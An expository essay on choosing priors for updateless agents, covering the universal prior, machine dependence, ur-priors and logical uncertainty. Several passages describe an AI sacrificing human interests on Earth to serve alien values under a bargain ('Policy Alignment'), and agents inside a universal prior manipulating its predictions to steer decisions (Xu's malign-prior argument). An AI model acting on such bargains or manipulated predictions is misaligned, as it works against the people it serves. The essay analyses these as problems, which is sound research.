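Someone choosing a prior before seeing any evidence may want one that gives every possible world some probability and assumes as little as possible about any of them. The usual candidate is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, measuring simplicity by the length of the computer programs that produce them.

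### Weighting worlds by program length

Take a universal machine U, which is an idealised computer that can run any program, and suppose that programs and observations are both strings of zeros and ones. As Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets it out, the prior probability of a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the programs p that make U print a string beginning with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Only minimal programs count, so adding unused digits to the end of a program doesn't produce a new one. If just two programs print x, one of 10 bits and one of 12, then M(x) is 1/1,024 + 1/4,096, or about 0.0012. This is roughly the chance that U would print x if someone wrote its program by tossing a fair coin.

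A nearly equivalent definition suits an agent that has to compare worlds. It gives each computable world ν a weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, but no computable world gets a weight of zero.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that an agent needs some preference of this kind before it can learn anything. Suppose an unknown rule maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and an agent has seen it map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Of the 19¹⁶ rules that fit, equally many give each possible answer for 0, so an agent that began with equal probabilities for all rules has learned nothing about the answer for 0. Experience with earlier rules can't supply the preference, because the same counting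 argument applies to the sequence of rules.

### Why the choice of machine hardly affects prediction

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In most programming languages, it takes less code to print zeros forever than to print ten zeros and then ones. Neth points out that the reverse is true in a suitably "gruesome" language, and an agent that measured simplicity in that language could expect a one after seeing ten zeros.

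Defenders of the universal prior usually answer with the invariance theorem. One universal machine can run another's programs if it first reads a compiler, a fixed piece of code that translates between them. If the compilers between two machines are at most c bits long in both directions, then switching machines changes the length of any hypothesis's shortest program by at most c bits and its weight by at most a factor of 2^c, with the same c for every hypothesis.

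This constant does little harm to prediction. Suppose a program of K bits prints the true sequence, and the agent always guesses whichever digit it thinks more probable. The prior gives the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K). Whenever the agent guesses wrong, the actual digit had a probability of one half or less, so after m wrong guesses the probability of the sequence is at most 2^(−m). Therefore m can't be greater than K. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites this bound. Under it, a 30-bit compiler raises the maximum number of errors by only 30, however long the sequence is.

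Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for worlds that involve chance, as Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (2001) recounts. If we square the differences between the agent's probabilities for the next digit and the true ones, and add up these squares over all steps, the expected total is at most K(μ) × ln 2, where μ is the process that generates the data. Raising K(μ) by thirty bits adds about 21 to this limit. Because the total is finite, the errors must approach zero.

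An updating agent with a universal prior can learn any computable regularity without anyone building in assumptions about Earth. Universal priors for different machines also meet the condition of the merging theorems, so updating agents that use them should come to agree. These are good reasons for an agent that will update to start from a universal prior.

### Thirty bits in Lizard World

An updateless agent never corrects the ratio between the prior probabilities of two branches, so the constant can permanently affect its policy. Demski gave equal prior probabilities to Earth and Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone who behaves like an updating agent. A universal prior would set those probabilities by program length.

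Suppose that a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 on Earth, as usual, and that the lizards give r dollars to an agent whose policy is to refuse. The agent should refuse if

r × P(Lizard World) / P(Earth) > $4,950

| Shortest program for Lizard World | P(Lizard World) / P(Earth) | Reward above which the agent refuses on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits longer than Earth's | about 1 in a billion | $5.3 trillion |
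| Same length as Earth's | 1 | $4,950 |
| 30 bits shorter than Earth's | about a billion | $0.000005 |

Under the invariance theorem, two machines with 30-bit compilers can differ by as much as the top and bottom rows, because switching machines can lengthen one world's program and shorten the other's. An updating agent on Earth would soon recover from the bottom row. Each observation twice as likely on Earth as in Lizard World cancels one bit, so 30 would be enough. An updateless agent that makes the same observations will still refuse to pay Omega for the sake of a tiny fraction of a cent.

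Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary text, and real programming languages differ by far more. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists programs for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The programs take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. If these are the shortest possible, the first and last languages differ by 720 bits on this one hypothesis, and the weights they give it differ by a 217-digit factor.

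The lizards only want the agent to refuse some bets, but other inhabitants of likely worlds might want more. Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018) describes a world that has a higher universal prior probability than ours and contains beings like Omega. These beings offer to serve an AI's values in their own universe if it serves alien values in most universes, including ours. Suppose their world's program is 20 bits shorter than Earth's, which makes their world about a million times as probable, and the AI rates how well each world goes from zero to one. The AI should then give up everything on Earth for an improvement of just over one millionth in their world.

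Demski doesn't think this particular bargain is very likely, but finds it quite plausible that some strange universes have more weight than ours and would offer something similar. If the weights are right, the AI isn't making a mistake, because by its own values it gains more elsewhere than it loses here. But a 20-bit advantage may come only from the choice of programming language. Demski proposes judging the AI's policy by human beliefs instead of a universal prior.

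### Imagined gods

In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Dai questioned whether only updateless agents have this problem. Dai described an ordinary Bayesian who gives a high prior probability to a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples. This person avoids apples for life, and no evidence changes their mind. Dai suggested that a reasonable prior would give such gods very little probability, which would solve the problem for both kinds of agent.

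Demski agreed the point was important but thought updateless agents were significantly worse off, because an updating agent has three remedies. Evidence can count against a hypothesis about heaven or hell. A simplicity prior can penalise such a hypothesis for the extra detail it needs. A designer can also correct the agent's estimates of value directly through feedback. In the Lizard World example, neither evidence on Earth nor feedback changes the weights an updateless agent uses, and a simplicity prior needn't make Lizard World improbable.

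Evidence doesn't help against Dai's god either, since a god who never intervenes leaves none. But a program for Earth plus a hidden god will usually be longer than a program for Earth alone, because it normally has to describe Earth and then add the god. Lizard World is an alternative to Earth, so its program doesn't have to describe Earth and can be shorter than Earth's.

Demski considers whether the lizards would have to specify Earth to reward what the agent does there, which would lengthen their program. They could avoid this by rewarding behaviour in a great many worlds. If utility has an upper limit, each world's share of the reward might then be small, but the lizards could get round this by rewarding only agents that refuse everywhere. Dai is right that a good enough prior would solve the problem, but the examples cast doubt on whether a universal prior is good enough.

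### Bad universal priors

Leike and Hutter show that a universal prior can contain a god much like Dai's and give it most of the weight. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts with a universal prior over computable environments, updates on everything it sees, and maximises its expected reward, with later rewards counting for less. There is no invariance theorem for AIXI, because the choice of universal Turing machine used to define the prior can determine almost everything AIXI does.

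To prove this, they take any computable policy π, an ordinary universal prior ξ, and a small number ε. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives it zero reward for ever once it does anything else. The mixture

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

is also a universal prior, because it still gives some weight to every computable environment. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior.

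As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so their weights relative to each other stay at 1/(1+ε) for ν and ε/(1+ε) for ξ. Total reward lies between zero and one, so departing from π is worth at most ε/(1+ε). If ξ predicts that π will earn more than ε, the agent always follows π. For example, it might follow a policy that predicts every third digit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, which is worse than guessing at random.

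Requiring short compilers would not reliably exclude such priors, because the dogmatic machine needs only about log₂(1/ε) bits to run the ordinary one, or about ten bits for an ε of 0.001. The compiler in the other direction is longer because it must also describe π, but it needn't be very long if π is simple. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction by pairing every environment with a heavily weighted twin that is identical until the agent departs from π.

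Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior, for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Its machine reads m extra digits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions. Every policy is then equally good when averaged over all programs. They consider both machines unnatural, but nobody has a definition of "natural" that would exclude them.

AIXI may never find out what other actions would do, because it only learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. If it departed from π once and nothing terrible happened, it could discard ν. Some exploration therefore helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts on it for a while. Leike and Hutter warn that an agent may have to explore in ways it knows are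 probably very harmful or dangerous. Exploration wouldn't help an updateless agent against the lizards, because it already knows that it isn't in Lizard World.

### Agents inside the hypotheses

The dogmatic prior arises only if someone chooses a bad machine. Xu, developing an argument by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, thinks that even an innocently chosen universal prior may give power to agents that want to manipulate whoever uses it.

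Suppose somebody uses a universal prior to predict what a person will type next. One program that does this simulates our universe and reads off the typing, but it may need many bits to specify where in the universe the person is. Another program simulates a universe with simpler laws, in which intelligent agents have evolved and learned to simulate ours. If these agents work out that somebody is using a universal prior, they have a reason to influence its predictions. They can choose a place in their universe that a short program would read, such as one cell at regular intervals, and make it show correct predictions of our data. Their program then fits everything we observe. When we face an important decision, they make the cell show whatever will get us to act as they want.

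Xu guesses that a program for such a universe might need about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. By contrast, specifying one important decision made with one version of the prior probably takes at least a million bytes. The manipulators' program only has to be shorter than other programs that predict equally well. The manipulators can also concentrate on users whose machine happens to make the manipulators' universe simple, which Xu guesses might be between one in a million and one in a billion.

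One objection is that a program that predicts well and then misleads must be longer than one that just predicts well. Xu answers that the change of behaviour needs no extra code, because it follows from what the simulated agents want. Another objection is that agents with different aims would cancel each other out. Xu replies that weight falls so steeply with program length that a single simple universe may have most of the influence under any given machine. Simulating other universes might also not be worth the agents' resources, which Xu treats as an open empirical question.

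All these figures are guesses, and nobody can compute the universal prior to check them. The argument gives a reason to distrust the prior without showing that manipulators would succeed. It also applies to updating agents, since the manipulators would influence an agent through its predictions. But there is a simpler way to influence an updateless agent. The beings in *Policy Alignment* only have to live in a world with a high prior probability and keep their side of a bargain, without simulating Earth accurately or deceiving anyone.

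### Versions that a computer could use

No algorithm can calculate the universal prior exactly, because none can find the shortest program for an arbitrary string. A real agent would need an approximation, and Neth argues that this undermines the claim that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulates. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior gives zero probability to some computable sequence. One can construct such a sequence by repeatedly calculating which next digit is more likely under the prior and writing down the other. Two approximations may exclude different sequences, in which case the merging theorems no longer guarantee agreement. An updateless agent gives no weight to a world that its approximation excludes when it chooses a policy.

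The exact universal prior has gaps too. In a mailing-list message, *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) points out that computation is a small part of mathematics. Dai feared that someone would program a universal prior into an AI, which would then believe that nothing non-computable can exist, whatever it observed.

In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) analyze the extra prediction error of a predictor whose expected loss under the universal prior is within η of the minimum. Averaged over worlds, weighted by the prior, this error is at most a constant times η. In a particular world μ, however, it can be on the order of η × 2^K(μ), and Li and Teng prove that this happens for infinitely many worlds. For an η of 0.001 and a world with a complexity of 30 bits, that is about a million.

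An updateless agent would tend to overlook this problem because it judges policies by their average performance over the prior, and the approximation does nearly as well on that measure as the exact version. But the approximation might do very badly on Earth if Earth needs a long program to describe it.

### Can anyone find the right machine?

In a 2007 message, Dai asked "Why that UTM [universal Turing machine] and not some other?" and added that we don't even know what a justification would look like. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find one. Müller imagined machines that simulate one another with probabilities set by the lengths of their compilers, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. Requiring short compilers to and from some reference machine only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

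An agent could instead spread its prior over all the machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) defines such a prior to model learning from a dataset, and proves it equivalent to an ordinary universal prior. Somebody still has to choose how much weight each machine gets, which amounts to choosing a machine.

Another approach is to trust only conclusions that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as standard practice in algorithmic information theory and adopts it for its own theory. It works well for theorems about long-run prediction, but it would settle very little for an updateless agent, because a prior can give any computable world almost any weight below one and still be universal. Whether the lizards' offer is worth taking, for example, would depend on the choice of machine.

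Dai concluded, more radically, that the weights may express how much one cares about what happens in different worlds, and can therefore be subjective. On this view there is no correct machine, and an agent that gives Lizard World a billion times the weight of Earth has odd concerns but isn't mistaken. That position may be consistent, but it is still a good reason not to choose the machine for convenience, since doing so would give the agent concerns that nobody intended.

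Ebtekar and colleagues make the most substantial recent proposal. They give up on absolute simplicity and instead measure how accessible a hypothesis is from an "information vantage point", which is everything the agent can already access. The text of *Hamlet*, for example, takes many bits to write out but very few to point to if one has a copy. They choose a machine whose programs can use all of this information, and prove that another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data.

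This makes good sense for prediction, where more background information generally helps. It would also weaken the lizards' influence if the vantage point included a long record of Earth's history, because a program could then describe Earth by pointing to the record but would have to write out Lizard World in full. But the record may also include Omega's coin toss. To describe the heads branch, a program would then have to copy the record and specify which entry to change. With a million entries this takes about 20 bits, so heads would have roughly one millionth of the weight of tails, and paying Omega is worthwhile only if heads has more than one hundredth. An updateless agent would need a vantage point that includes enough about Earth to discount the lizards but leaves out the toss. Ebtekar and colleagues, who are concerned with prediction, give no rule for choosing one.

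## Should it be the agent's first beliefs, or the beliefs it ought to have with no evidence?

A universal prior doesn't belong to any particular agent, which is one reason it is so hard to choose a machine for it. The alternative is to use the agent's own prior. Most agents had some beliefs before they learned much, and there may also be beliefs they ought to have had then. In his 2010 paper on binding, Meacham builds a decision theory on this idea and then asks which of these beliefs it should use.

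### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham starts from cases in which agents foresee a disaster and bring it about anyway. In one, from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units of utility. No single piece determines whether she accepts finitely or infinitely many, so she has a reason to accept every piece, and she ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused them all. If she could bind herself in advance, she would commit to stopping at some point. Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do, even if they never had the chance to bind themselves.

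The theory ranks comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, and a decision problem consists of the agent's credences (its degrees of belief) at the time, its utilities and the acts open to it. This is much like a policy, except that it responds to what the agent believes instead of directly to what it observes. The value of a strategy is

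CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ)

where the sum runs over possible worlds, iu(wᵢ) is the utility the agent initially gave to world wᵢ, and CS is the proposition that the agent follows the strategy. The term ic(wᵢ : CS) is the agent's initial credence in wᵢ on the supposition that CS is true. The colon leaves the kind of supposition open. An evidential agent uses its credence in wᵢ conditional on CS, and a causal agent uses its credence that wᵢ would come about if it followed the strategy. The agent then performs whatever act the highest-ranked strategy assigns to its present situation.

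If the prior is the agent's initial credences, this has the same form as V(π), so an agent that started with a credence of 0.5 in heads pays Omega after seeing tails.

An agent may not remember its initial credences. Standard decision theories don't have this problem, because they need only the agent's current credences, its current utilities and its options. Meacham offers a second version that needs no more than they do:

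CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) · u(wⱼ)

Here u is the agent's current utility function, and cr(icᵢ) is its current credence that icᵢ was its initial credence function. The inner sum gives the strategy's value under one candidate for the initial credences, and the outer sum averages these values across the candidates. Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026) mentions a similar arrangement, in which the agent's state includes both its prior and its updated beliefs.

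Suppose an agent in counterfactual mugging can't remember whether its initial credence in heads was 0.5, like Ada's, or 0.005, like Ben's, and thinks the two equally likely. The average is 0.2525, so paying is worth

0.2525 × $10,000 − 0.7475 × $100 = $2,450.25

and the agent pays.

This assumes that seeing tails tells the agent nothing about its old credences. If the agent thinks its old credence in heads matched the coin's real chance of landing heads, tails is about twice as likely if that credence was 0.005 as if it was 0.5. After tails, its credence that it started at 0.5 falls from one half to about one third, and its average over the two falls to about 0.17. At the usual stakes the agent still pays. But with a prize of $400, the expected value of paying is about $26 before the toss and about −$15 after tails, so the agent would refuse a request it had wanted to accept. The second version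 can therefore bring back some dynamic inconsistency.

### Why obey old credences?

Several people complained to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current credences, not its initial ones. Meacham replies that this complaint is hard to state without begging the question. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility in the standard way, the complaint assumes the standard theory is right. If it means doing what cohesive decision theory prescribes, an agent that follows the theory is already doing what is reasonable by its current credences. The complainant might instead be asking why anyone should believe cohesive decision theory. Meacham answers that we should believe it to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice.

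The first part of this reply answers the quick version of the complaint. The second part depends on intuitions about cases, and Meacham admits that some of these count against the theory. Under its evidential version, an agent should leave $1,000 behind in a transparent box. An alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar should also go there, even though they expect to start drinking. This is because the best strategy is to go and stay sober, and the formula values each strategy on the assumption that the agent will follow it.

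DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* takes a more radical position, using the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality. On this view, a person at different times is no more a single decision-maker than several people are. The time-slices have mostly the same values but different evidence, and none has a privileged point of view. If so, an agent that hoped before the toss that it would pay, but refuses afterwards, isn't inconsistent in any way that matters to rationality.

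That is a serious objection to obeying the credences of one's first stage, which was only one of many and probably the worst informed. It has less force against adopting a standpoint that no stage ever held. The strength of the reply to the complaint therefore depends on what "initial credences" means, and Meacham considers three possibilities.

### Three readings of "initial credences"

The most literal reading is that the prior is the set of credences the agent actually had first. Meacham finds this uncomfortable because it seems arbitrary to use an agent's first credences rather than, say, its last.

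When an agent forms its first beliefs can also be an accident. Suppose a maker switches on one robot a minute before Omega's toss and another of the same design a minute after, with the result already in its memory. The first robot's initial credence in heads is 0.5, and the second's is zero. By the time Omega asks for the money, they believe the same things about the coin, but the first robot pays and the second refuses.

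In *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, Meacham later used a robot of this kind to criticise theories that base all of an agent's later beliefs on its first ones. If somebody deletes the robot's memory, such a theory requires it to stay as confident as before, even though it has lost its evidence. Some possible agents have no first credences, for example because they have always existed. Others start with credences that break the rules of probability, so it is unclear how to calculate later ones from them.

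Meacham prefers to read the initial credences as the agent's ur-priors, the credences it ought to have if it had no evidence. The two robots then have the same standpoint if they ought to have the same ur-prior. That standpoint doesn't include the result of the toss, so they make the same choice.

Dennis Whitcomb suggested the third reading, which uses the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation, and perhaps that subject's initial utilities too. If we count starting life with "tails" in memory as part of that situation, the ideal subject has the same problem as the second robot. If we don't, the ideal subject starts without evidence and presumably has the ur-prior, so this reading adds little to the previous one, at least for beliefs.

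### What epistemologists use ur-priors for

Philosophers introduced ur-priors to explain what people should believe, and most of the literature has nothing to do with Omega. The usual Bayesian rule starts from the agent's previous credences and conditions them on each new piece of evidence. The alternative skips the previous credences:

cr(A) = up(A | E)

where up is the ur-prior, E is all the evidence the agent has now, and A is any proposition. Meacham traces rules of this form back to Rudolf Carnap in 1950 and lists later examples by Isaac Levi (1980), Timothy Williamson (2000), Michael Titelbaum (2013) and Hedden (2015). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* compares Carnap's probability measures to David Lewis's initial credence functions, which describe agents at the beginning of their epistemic lives, before they have learned anything.

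The ur-prior rule handles forgetting better than ordinary conditioning does. Someone who sees a fair coin land heads gives heads a credence of one. If they later forget the result, their credence should go back to about 0.5, but ordinary conditioning never lowers a credence of one. The ur-prior rule does, because the result is no longer part of E. The rule also corrects mistakes. If someone miscalculates on Monday and gets new evidence on Tuesday, ordinary conditioning builds on Monday's error, while under the ur-prior rule they redo the whole calculation.

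Epistemologists like ur-priors partly because they free an agent from its own past. But an ur-prior can tie an updateless agent to its past, because the agent keeps using it to weigh branches it knows are not real.

Epistemologists also disagree about what an ur-prior is. On what Meacham calls the functional understanding, an ur-prior is any function that yields the agent's credences at every time when conditioned on the agent's evidence at that time. This is enough to describe beliefs but may not be enough to choose a policy. Meacham notes that if an agent has had some piece of evidence all its life, a function can give that evidence any probability above zero and still fit the agent's credences. For the robot that has always known the coin landed tails, a function that gives heads 0.5 fits, and so does one that gives heads 0.005. The robot would pay Omega under the first and refuse under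 the second, and nothing in its history favours either function. The robot that had beliefs about the coin before the toss doesn't have this problem, because a function must reproduce those beliefs too.

Another option is to identify the ur-prior with the agent's evidential standards, meaning roughly what it now finds plausible apart from any evidence. Meacham thinks the most promising theory of belief uses the closest rational approximation to these standards. The standards can change without new data. A scientist might come to care more about unifying phenomena and less about simplicity, and then reassess two theories. An updateless agent with this kind of ur-prior could stop taking Lizard World seriously simply because it came to find Lizard World implausible.

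However, the agent could also change its standards when convenient. After the coin lands tails, its updated beliefs imply that it would save $100 by switching to standards that make heads inherently improbable. Meacham gives no rule for how standards may change over time, and notes that some philosophers may not want one. The lack of such a rule is a weakness for an updateless agent, since Omega's offer is only worth making to agents who keep the same standards when they lose.

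### One rational ur-prior or many?

Evidential Uniqueness is the thesis that any total body of evidence makes exactly one state of belief rational. If it holds even for an agent without evidence, there is exactly one rational ur-prior. Carnap, Williamson and Hedden accept the thesis, according to Meacham. Its opponents, often called permissivists, think reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. For example, if the data don't favor either of two theories, but one is simpler and the other unifies more, it is hard to see why only one way of weighing these virtues should be rational.

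For an ordinary coin, the dispute may not matter much. Many Bayesians on both sides accept something like Lewis's Principal Principle, which ties an agent's credence in an outcome to its beliefs about the outcome's chance. If Ben accepts that the coin is fair, he can't rationally give heads 0.005. But the principle doesn't help with Earth and Lizard World, because nobody knows of a chance process that picked one over the other. A permissivist may have to say that an agent is rational even if it gives Lizard World so much weight that it turns down every request from Omega.

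Those who accept uniqueness can say that such an agent has made a mistake, but they may not be able to say what it should have believed instead. Meacham points out that asserting that a single rational credence function exists is different from describing it in detail. A universal prior would be one candidate. Without a description, an agent that accepts uniqueness still has to work out which standpoint is the right one.

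If there is one right ur-prior, the agent can be uncertain about what it is. In Meacham's second formula, cr(icᵢ) is then the agent's current credence that a given function is the right one, and it can change as the agent thinks more about how to set priors. This helps an agent that used 0.5 for heads and concludes, after much reflection, that the right figure was 0.001. It refuses to pay once it is more than about 98 per cent sure of this conclusion, though it still ignores that the coin landed tails.

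Averaging over candidates also has a drawback, which is that a candidate the agent thinks is almost certainly wrong can determine what it does if the reward is large enough. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that the right ur-prior gives practically all its weight to Earth, and gives the remaining one per cent to a candidate that favours Lizard World just as strongly. Paying Omega is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900, so the agent should refuse if the lizards offer more than about $490,000.

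Uniqueness also allows a more ambitious theory. Meacham defines a global comprehensive strategy (GCS), which gives every possible agent a strategy, and values it as

GCoEU(GCS) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) Σⱼ oupᵢ(wⱼ : GCS) · u(wⱼ)

where each oupᵢ is a candidate for the one objective ur-prior, and cr and u are again the agent's current credences and utilities. Each agent does its own part of the highest-ranked global strategy. The objective ur-prior is useful here because otherwise someone would have to decide whose prior to use for all the agents together. Agents with the same utilities and the same credences about the ur-prior would rank global strategies in the same way and could coordinate without communicating. Agents that want different things might still clash, because each uses its own u.

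Even if the right ur-prior exists, it can't be neutral. Schwarz (2025) argues that if evidence can ever support a conclusion without proving it, the prior must be biased against scenarios in which the evidence is misleading. Someone who seems to see a table might be a brain in a vat being fed the same experiences. Those experiences fit both hypotheses, so they can favour the table only if the prior already did. This partly answers the charge in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that a prior which captures nothing about reality is only a set of mistaken beliefs. A good ur-prior would capture the fact that appearances are usually a fair guide. That should reduce the weight of worlds where Omega is lying about the coin, but not the weight of Lizard World, because its inhabitants see accurately where they live.

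An agent's first beliefs may be safer in this respect. A robot whose maker gave it a basic knowledge of Earth has little reason to worry about what lizards would pay. Its first beliefs are more arbitrary than an ur-prior but also better informed, which helps as long as they don't include the result of Omega's coin toss.

### Standpoints before the agent exists

In some problems, even a commitment made at an agent's first moment is too late to causally affect a prediction about the agent. Newcomb's problem is like the earlier case of the two transparent boxes, except that the boxes are closed and the $1 million is there if the predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000. Meacham imagines that the predictor made this prediction before the agent was born. A causal agent that could bind itself from birth would still take both boxes, because nothing it does can affect the prediction, and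 it could expect only $1,000. An evidential agent treats its own strategy as evidence about what the predictor foresaw, so it binds itself to take one box and can expect the $1 million.

Meacham then changes the case so that the agent is born knowing what is in the boxes. Now the evidential agent also takes both boxes. It has never had credences on which leaving the $1,000 would make it richer. Meacham concludes that the usual criticism of agents who end up poor doesn't apply here, because it applies to agents who foresee that another choice would make them rich and still don't make it.

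An ur-prior gives a different answer, because it doesn't include the contents of the boxes. If the predictor has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, an evidential agent values the policies as follows:

| Policy | Expected value by the ur-prior |
|---|---|
| Take only the box that may hold the million | $999,000 |
| Take both boxes | $2,000 |

The agent therefore takes one box, even if it was born knowing that the box is empty, in which case it gets nothing. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to prefer the agent's first beliefs. But such an agent is unlucky to be in a world where the predictor was wrong, and most agents with its policy are rich.

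The flower-planting case in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* goes further by making the agent's existence depend on its policy. Someone wants an agent that plants flowers but gives it an arbitrary utility function. They study its code and run it only if they can predict that it will plant flowers. Planting flowers lowers the agent's utility, but by less than never existing would. Should it plant them?

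Suppose existing is worth 10 units to the agent, planting reduces that by 3, and a world without the agent is worth 0. Planting is then worth 7 whether or not the agent takes its existence for granted. Refusing is worth 0 from a standpoint that leaves open whether the agent will exist, but 10 once the agent takes its existence for granted. An agent with the second standpoint would refuse, so its creator never runs it.

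Demski points out that the agent must therefore choose its policy before it can infer that it exists. This may be impossible if its starting information includes facts about itself or anything from its senses. Almost any agent's first beliefs will include such information, so they are a poor standpoint here. An ur-prior is early enough, but the agent then needs to assign a utility to worlds in which it was never created. By stipulation, these worlds are worse for the agent. An agent that cared only about how its life went, and not whether it existed, would have no reason to plant anything.

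An agent reasoning from a standpoint this early must also consider creators who never existed. Suppose the creator might instead have been one who ran only agents that would never plant flowers for anybody. If the ur-prior gives this creator a probability of q and the flower-lover the rest, planting for the flower-lover has an expected value of 7 × (1 − q) and never planting has an expected value of 10 × q. The agent should plant only if q is below about 0.41, and meeting its actual creator doesn't change q. A reader of Demski's post thought that an AI system that is updateless about too much may give up control to entities that we don't think of as existing, while one that is updateless about too little could miss opportunities for cooperation.

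### Old beliefs and new values

AI researcher Richard Ngo finds it suspicious that an updateless agent goes back to its earlier beliefs but keeps its present utility function. If the agent goes back so far that it doesn't know who or where it is, it is unclear how it could know what it cares about.

Meacham's two versions of cohesive decision theory differ in which utilities they use. The first uses the agent's initial utilities, so someone who has outgrown their early values must keep acting on them. The second combines initial credences with current utilities, which is the combination Ngo questions.

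Suppose an agent will care only about paperclips if Omega's coin lands tails and only about lollipops if it lands heads. Omega asks for 100 paperclips on tails, and on heads it gives the agent 10,000 lollipops if the agent would have given up the paperclips on tails. After tails, the agent's current utility function gives lollipops no value, so the agent refuses even though it is updateless about the coin.

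The standpoint could instead choose a policy for both of the agent's possible selves, each with its own values. It then needs an exchange rate. If a lollipop is worth λ times as much to one self as a paperclip is to the other, the agent should pay when

0.5 × 10,000 × λ > 0.5 × 100

or when λ is above 0.01. But the two utility functions don't determine λ. Multiplying either of them by a thousand would change λ without changing anything that self would choose on its own. Ngo sees no standard way to make this comparison, and suggests going back to an earlier set of preferences as well as earlier beliefs, including preferences about how one's values should develop.

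This suggestion fits first beliefs better than ur-priors. A young agent usually wants something, even if its wishes are crude. There may be beliefs that an agent ought to have with no evidence, but desires that it ought to have before it knows anything about itself are much less plausible. Whitcomb's ideal subject would need such desires if its initial utilities were to replace the agent's own.

A defender of updatelessness could treat the agent's true values as one more unknown for it to learn about. The usual calculation then works only if the standpoint already contains a rule for inferring those values from experience. Choosing that rule raises Ngo's question again, because different rules would suit different selves.

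*Coherent Care* proposes that an agent's uncertainty about its values should determine how updateless it is. An agent may refuse to pay Omega because it wants to do well in the real world rather than some other one. Demski would treat such an agent as uncertain about what to care about, and the coin toss as helping to settle that. The agent behaves like an updating agent if every fact is relevant to its values in this way, and is fully updateless if it is certain of its values from the start. Demski has not worked out all the details of the cases in between.

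## Should the prior be ignorant of mathematical facts?

An ur-prior leaves out everything the agent has observed, but it may still include all of mathematics, since mathematical facts can be worked out without observation. An agent with such a prior would already know every digit of pi. That knowledge makes no difference if Omega tosses a coin, but it matters if Omega uses a digit of pi instead.

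### A digit of pi in place of the coin

In Nesov's follow-up post, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Omega works out that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. Because the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid the $100 for an even digit.

An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has no reason to think either parity more likely. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, being an agent that pays is worth $4,950, as with the coin. After the calculation, odd has a probability of zero and paying is worth −$100. An updating agent therefore wants to pay before the calculation and refuses afterwards, although it has done nothing but think in between. Refusing may seem more reasonable here than with the coin, because the coin could have landed heads but the digit could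 never have been odd. Nesov used the example to argue against that intuition.

Vladimir Slepnev (2012), in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, argues that it is hard to justify refusing. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a program that will later play this game on the AI's behalf. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. The AI must decide whether the program pays when Omega asks. Making it pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives each parity a probability of 0.5 should accept, so it writes a program that pays even after proving that the digit is even. If the AI itself would refuse in that position, it has written a successor that chooses differently than it would, and it would have a reason to rewrite itself in the same way.

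Slepnev suggests that to avoid this, the maker of an updateless agent would have to give it a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that records what the maker didn't know. The agent would then have to keep this prior forever. Slepnev finds this startling because the digit may one day look as obvious to the agent as 2 + 2 = 4, yet the agent would still be making sacrifices for a world where arithmetic came out differently.

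A bargaining problem of Dai's prompted the post. Omega uses the millionth digit of pi to decide which of two agents controls a universe. One agent wants only paperclips and the other only staples. Whichever is in control can make 10¹⁰ of the things it wants or 10²⁰ of the things the other wants. Before either knows the digit, both should favour a deal in which the winner makes what the loser wants, since each then has an even chance of getting 10²⁰ instead of 10¹⁰. Once the winner has calculated the digit, it has nothing to gain from the deal.

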